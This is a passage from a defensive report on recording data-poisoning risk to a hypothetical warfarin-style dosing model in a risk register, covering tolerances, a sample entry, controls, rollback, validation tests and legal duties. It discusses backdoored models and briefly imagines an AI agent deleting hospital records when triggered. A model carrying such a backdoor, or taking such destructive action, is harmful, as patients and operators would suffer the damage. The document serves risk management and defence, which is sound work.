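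Rules based on exposure can still keep a rare, severe risk off the register or away from senior staff. The main report allows organisations to set a minimum exposure for including a risk. If the company set it at $50,000, an estimated likelihood of 0.1% would keep poisoning off the register. The prioritisation report suggests, as an example, that senior staff should manage any risk with an exposure above $1 million. Poisoning's exposure is well below that figure, although it could close the company. A second threshold based on the size of the loss alone would fix both problems.

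### Appetite, tolerance and acceptance

Risk appetite is the broad amount and type of risk that an organisation's leaders will accept in pursuit of its goals. Risk tolerance turns that into specific limits. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare provider whose board has little appetite for risks from weak access controls. The matching tolerance allows for some devices that can't yet support advanced authentication, but requires all critical healthcare applications to use more than one form of it.

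The most senior leaders set the risk appetite, though they may delegate the cybersecurity part to a specialist such as the chief information security officer. Managers below them usually set the tolerances, which must stay within that appetite. The dosing company's board might say it has no appetite for a model failure that could close the company. Managers could then set two tolerances: no single failure may cost more than $5 million, and staff must be able to withdraw any model within three days.

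If a risk exceeds its tolerance, staff first try to reduce or share it. If that fails, they can give up the activity or ask the managers who set the tolerance to reconsider it. For poisoning, staff should compare both the exposure and the loss from one event with the tolerance.

The authority to accept a risk should depend on its possible impact. The owner of a low-impact system may be able to approve its controls alone, while decisions with larger consequences need more oversight. In the dosing company, the board should decide whether to accept a risk that could cause losses larger than the company's reserves, and a data engineer shouldn't be able to accept it.

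Organisations also accept risks without deciding to. If the company agrees that it needs a better data check but can't fund one until next year, it has accepted the risk until then. The prioritisation report calls this implicit acceptance and recommends recording the planned action and its deadline. It also describes two ways of referring a risk to higher management. Escalation happens when a risk passes a threshold, such as going untreated for more than two financial periods. Elevation transfers the decision to someone more senior because the matter is especially sensitive.

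By November 18, 2026, officials had deleted four supporting documents for HM Treasury's *Orange Book* as out of date, according to its update log. One was the separate Risk Appetite Guidance Note, which advised UK public bodies on how much risk to accept.

### What ISO and the UK government advise

ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018), an international standard for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". It states that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining several methods of analysis. It doesn't give a formula for ranking such events.

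*The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's advice to public bodies, cites ISO 31000 but is more specific. It tells them to rate a risk's consequences at the "most credible worst-case scenario". It lists changing the likelihood and changing the consequences as separate options, with contingency planning under the second. It also asks how organisations design and test their contingency arrangements for high-impact risks.

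The UK's National Risk Register applies similar ideas to the whole country. The government updated it on July 14, 2026, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity. In its guide to the register, the government explains that it plans for the worst plausible version of each risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It estimates the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but uses two years for malicious acts because malicious threats change faster.

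Over two years, a yearly chance of 0.5% becomes 1 − 0.995², or just under 1.0%. The dosing company's full range of 0.05% to 5% a year becomes 0.1% to 9.8%. That covers four of the register's five likelihood bands, so putting poisoning in a single band would hide most of the uncertainty.

A register entry that records the worst-case impact of poisoning also needs the likelihood of that worst case, rather than the likelihood of any attack. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a company's training data is poisoned. In three quarters of cases the company finds the poisoning early and loses $2 million, and in the rest it loses $40 million. The expected annual loss is 1.5% × $2 million + 0.5% × $40 million, or $230,000. Multiplying 2% by $40 million gives $800,000, which is more than three times too high.

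The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. This approach suits poisoning because a hospital needs a way to calculate doses without its model, whether an attacker, a software fault or a power cut has made the model unusable. The hospital can therefore justify a backup plan without knowing how likely poisoning is.

### An entry for the dosing model

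A register entry should describe a cause, an event and its consequences. "Data poisoning" alone is too vague to analyse, as is "floods", an example from the main NIST report. The illustrative entry below assumes, as before, that an undetected poisoned model costs the company $3.3 million a month.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and category | 14, integrity of training data |
| Priority | 1. One event could cost four times the company's reserves and injure patients before anyone noticed. |
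| Risk description | If someone with access to a supplier's records adds false doses, and the company retrains the model without comparing them with prescriptions, the model could recommend excessive doses at every customer hospital for up to a year. This would cause bleeding injuries, compensation claims and the loss of customers. |
| Likelihood | 0.05–5% a year, with a working estimate of 0.5%. Confidence is low, because the estimate rests on judgement about access and motive. |
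| Impact | $40 million, if the company takes 12 months to find the problem |
| Exposure | $20,000 to $2 million a year, with a working estimate of $200,000 |
| Response type | Mitigate, then accept the remainder |
| Response | Independent dose limits, pharmacist review, versioned training data, a tested rollback and a rehearsed retraining plan |
| Response cost | $150,000 a year |
| Owner | Director of clinical products. The board must approve acceptance of the residual risk. |
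| Warning indicators | Unexplained growth in records from one source; a gap between errors on the training pool and on trusted records; more than 260 held recommendations per 10,000; a rise in bleeding incidents |
| Residual risk | 0.5% a year of losing about $5 million if the plan works, an exposure of $25,000. If the plan fails, the loss could still reach $40 million. |
| Review date | March 1, 2027, and after any retraining, new data source or alarm |
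| Status | Open. Controls are in place, and the next rehearsal is in February. |

The risk's owner is the person accountable for the decision and the loss. In this company, the owner is the director who decides where the model is used, although the head of data runs most of the controls. If the head of data owned the risk, nobody with power over sales could be held to the decision to withdraw the model.

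The first three warning indicators are leading indicators, which could reveal a problem before it injures many patients. The last is a lagging indicator, because it rises only after harm has begun. In its main report, NIST prefers leading indicators for this reason, but for poisoning they also produce false alarms, so the entry should name someone to investigate each alarm.

The register may need two more entries. If several of the company's models use the same supplier, the company should record the failure of all of them at once as a separate risk, with its own impact. The main report gives a similar example, in which a website and a help desk could fail together. The company should also include secondary losses, such as contract penalties, since omitting them would understate the impact.

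### The four responses

The company could **accept** the risk by continuing to use the model and setting money aside for the loss. This is reasonable if the company has $10 million and the loss would be $5 million, but not if the loss would be $40 million. Acceptance also requires monitoring. The main report allows an organisation to release its reserve once the time for a risk has passed, but the risk of poisoning has no end date. A bad record that arrived last year can still affect the next retraining, so a year without a loss is a weak reason to release the reserve.

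The company could **avoid** the risk by no longer retraining on figures that patients send in, or by replacing the model with a published dosing table. Either would remove a route for poison, but without fresh data the model may become outdated, and the table may give some patients worse doses than the model did. The register should include these drawbacks in its comparison of the options.

**Transfer.** Insurance or a contract with the data supplier could pay for some of the damage. The prioritisation report gives an example of the limits of insurance, in which a natural disaster has a 10% yearly chance of cutting an organisation's communications and costing it $1.5 million. Insurance would cost $150,000 a year, equal to the expected loss, and would not repair the organisation's reputation. Its managers eventually chose to bury the cables for $250,000, which would pay for itself in under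 two years if it removed the risk. A supplier's promise to pay for poisoning damage is also limited, because one corrupted data set could harm all the supplier's customers at once, and the supplier might not have enough money for all their claims.

**Mitigate.** NIST divides controls into five kinds, and each has a version for poisoning:

- Preventive controls, such as restricting who can change records, keep poison out.
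- Deterrent controls, such as telling contractors that the company logs every change, discourage attempts.
- Detective controls, such as a trusted holdout, reveal poison that gets in.
- Corrective controls, such as returning to an earlier model, limit the harm afterwards.
- Compensating controls make up for a weakness elsewhere. A pharmacist who reviews unusual doses can catch some errors that the data checks missed.

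Most organisations will combine responses. The sample entry mitigates the risk first and asks the board to accept only what remains.

### Lowering the likelihood or limiting the loss

Suppose the company can afford one of two new controls, each costing $150,000 a year. The first would halve the likelihood of poisoning, and the second would cap the loss at $5 million but leave the likelihood unchanged.

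| | No new control | Halve the likelihood | Cap the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly likelihood | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Loss if it happens | $40 million | $40 million | $5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $200,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected yearly saving | – | $100,000 | $175,000 |
| Saving after the control's cost | – | −$50,000 | $25,000 |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |

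At the estimated likelihood, only the cap saves more than it costs, and only the cap removes the chance of ruin. The likelihood, p, is uncertain, but the cap always saves 1.75 times as much as halving the likelihood, because the cap saves p × $35 million and halving saves p × $20 million. On expected loss alone, the cap is worth buying only if p is above 0.43%, and halving the likelihood only if p is above 0.75%.

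Buying both would be poor value on these figures. Once the loss is capped, halving the likelihood saves only another $12,500 a year.

The cap may not always work. If it works in a share w of cases, and the company loses the full $40 million in the rest, the cap saves w × $175,000. It must work at least 86% of the time to cover its cost, and 57% of the time to save as much as halving the likelihood would. If it works 80% of the time, the company still has a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin.

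These comparisons require the costs and savings to cover the same period. A preventive control that cost $150,000 once and lasted ten years would be much cheaper than one that cost $150,000 every year. The cost is an estimate too. The prioritisation report suggests combining an optimistic figure O, a most likely figure M and a pessimistic figure P:

expected cost = (O + 4M + P)/6

Cost estimates of $110,000, $140,000 and $230,000 give a combined estimate of $150,000. At the pessimistic cost of $230,000, however, the cap would cost more than it is expected to save.

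Prevention would be the better choice if a control stopped more than 87.5% of attacks, because it would then save more than the cap. Prevention matters most when the harm is immediate and irreversible, because there is no time to limit it. For example, an AI agent that deletes a hospital's records after seeing a trigger could do all its damage in minutes.

How the company caps its loss matters to patients. If each injury costs $400,000, a $40 million loss represents 100 injured patients and a $5 million loss about 12. Withdrawing the model early enough to keep the loss to $5 million would prevent the other injuries. An insurance policy that paid everything above $5 million would in theory limit the company's loss to the same amount, but all 100 patients would still be injured.

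### Measures that limit the damage

At $3.3 million a month, losses reach the $5 million cap in about six weeks. To stay under the cap, the company must detect the problem and withdraw the model within that time, or reduce the monthly losses.

Dose limits reduce the monthly harm even if nobody has noticed the poison. The company might hold any recommendation above 70 milligrams a week, or more than 20% from the patient's current dose, until a pharmacist checks it. These numbers are illustrations, and clinicians would have to choose the real ones. If the limits prevented three quarters of the harm, losses would grow by about $0.8 million a month and the company would have six months instead of six weeks.

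The limits should come from clinical evidence independent of the training data, since poisoned records could shift any limit learned from them. The limits work best against large errors. If a backdoor raised a patient's recommended dose from 30 milligrams to 90, the new dose would exceed both limits, but a dose raised to 33 would exceed neither.

Human review works best for these held cases. A pharmacist who looks at one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that every dose is 10% too high, and one who must approve thousands of recommendations may stop reading them closely. The number of held cases can also help detect a problem. If the rules normally hold 2% of recommendations, the company would expect 200 in every 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 260 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number and would justify an investigation, though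 a change in the patients could also explain it.

To be able to recover from poisoning, the company should keep an unchangeable copy of the training set for each version of the model, with the source and arrival date of every record. If it later learns that one supplier's data were bad, it can find every affected model and refit each one without those records. If it has kept only the latest training set, it may not be able to separate the bad records from the good.

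Rollback means replacing the current model with an earlier one, which must be from before the poisoning began. Abtahi and colleagues estimated that hospitals would often take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning. A company that retrains every month and keeps only its last three models could therefore find that all three are poisoned. Keeping two years of versions would be safer. The company could also keep a dosing table that doesn't use the training data, in case no version is trustworthy or the old ones have become inaccurate.

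The same estimate is a reason to doubt the cap, because withdrawing a model within three days achieves little if the company takes a year to discover that the model should be withdrawn. The plan needs either faster detection than Abtahi and colleagues expect or limits that greatly reduce the harm done before detection.

A retraining plan describes how to remove suspect records, refit the model, test it and return it to service. The company can rehearse the plan by adding marked false records to a copy of the data and asking a team that doesn't know which records are false to find them and restore the model. The rehearsal should separately time detection, the decision to withdraw the model, and the hospitals' switch to a replacement, because these three stages determine the loss. Retraining can take longer if the replacement is safe.

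Rehearsals may also expose simple obstacles, such as a hospital's software not accepting the older version, or the only person with authority to withdraw the model being on holiday. Some of these measures are cheap enough to justify even at the lowest estimate of likelihood, 0.05% a year. At that rate, capping the loss would save an expected $17,500 a year, which doesn't cover the full plan but might cover storage for old versions and a simple dose limit.

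### How test results change the entry

Each validation result should update a particular field in the register. A missed attack in a planted-record test raises the likelihood rating, because it shows that bad records can get through that route. The time a team takes to find the records affects the impact rating. A failed test on trusted data should change the status and start an investigation, and may justify withdrawing the model before anyone has confirmed the cause.

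Passing a test lowers the estimated chance that the tested version is poisoned, but not to zero. The entry should record the model version, the data, the date and the kinds of attack the test can detect, not just "passed validation".

Passing the test doesn't justify closing the entry. The test doesn't cover records that will arrive next month, and the company has to repeat it after each retraining. Passing also doesn't reduce the impact, because poison that escapes the test can do as much harm as before. If a pass set the likelihood to zero, the company would no longer have a justification for the dose limits and rehearsals, just when it had begun to rely on the test.

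Repeating the same test may add less assurance than it seems. Suppose a test catches 60% of poisoned models, and the company runs it three times in the first five weeks. Together, the three runs will catch 94% if their errors are independent, but only 60% if each run misses the same attacks. The cap covers its cost only if the tests catch at least 86%, so it does in the first case but not the second.

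The main NIST report recommends reviewing old risks every year and archiving those that no longer matter, with evidence that the organisation has resolved them over time. It also recommends checking the archive for risks that have returned. The dosing company could archive the entry if it permanently withdrew the model and no other product used the model's data, but not just because a year had passed without a known attack.

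### Duties that apply whatever the likelihood

The law requires some controls, so the company must apply them even when their expected saving is too small to justify them. In the prioritisation report's example, a manager decides that keeping customers' pharmaceutical records on an unencrypted laptop is an acceptable risk, but health and consumer protection rules forbid it whatever the exposure.

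Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Their safeguards must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, which the Act mentions by name. "Where appropriate" leaves room for judgement about which measures to use, but a low likelihood score doesn't exempt a system from the article. A dosing model would probably count as high-risk if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment before sale.

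As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these rules from August 2, 2026 to high-risk uses that it lists separately, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, at the latest. The register should therefore cite the amended text in force at each review, not a date from an older summary.

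Companies listed on US stock exchanges may also have to tell investors about the risk. The main NIST report quotes the Securities and Exchange Commission's view that companies must disclose material cybersecurity risks even if they "may not yet have been the target" of an attack. The likelihood of an attack can still affect whether a risk is material.

Government guidance is usually voluntary, though customers and regulators may treat it as a benchmark. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It lists maliciously modified data as one of three main areas of risk, along with the data supply chain and drift. Its recommendations include tracking where data came from, using cryptographic hashes to detect changes, and using digital signatures to verify who made them. These controls can detect changes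 made to a record after its source signed it, but not a record that was already false when signed, so the dosing company would still need to compare doses with prescriptions.

The register can mark such measures as mandatory or voluntary. Doing nothing is not an option when a measure is mandatory, so the useful comparison is between ways of complying.

### Do registers improve decisions?

There is little evidence that registers improve decisions. The NIST reports argue for them mainly from experience and reasoning, and their sample entries are invented. The prioritisation report states that many incidents became notorious because senior leaders didn't know that lower-level managers had accepted serious risks. That is a plausible reason to record who accepted each risk, but it doesn't show that organisations with registers have fewer such incidents. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also found no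 published evidence that risk matrices improve decisions.

A register can also do harm if managers assume that recording a risk deals with it. The prioritisation report warns about organisations that bury a risk in a folder for future treatment. Even a risk whose entry has an owner, a deadline and a response could be buried this way if the owner has no budget.

Counting incidents would be a poor way to test whether good registers reduce poisoning. Suppose researchers followed 100 companies with good registers and 100 without for ten years. If the registers halved each company's yearly likelihood of poisoning from 0.5% to 0.25%, the researchers would expect 2.5 incidents in the first group and 5 in the second. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, since it is smaller than its standard deviation of about 2.7.

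Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which managers choose between controls after reading one of two registers for the same risk. One register could show only exposure, and the other could also show the worst loss, the company's reserves and the reason for the priority. The dosing company can check its own register more simply by asking what each review changed. If three reviews in a row have led to no rehearsal and no change to budgets or controls, the entry is probably not affecting how the company manages poisoning.
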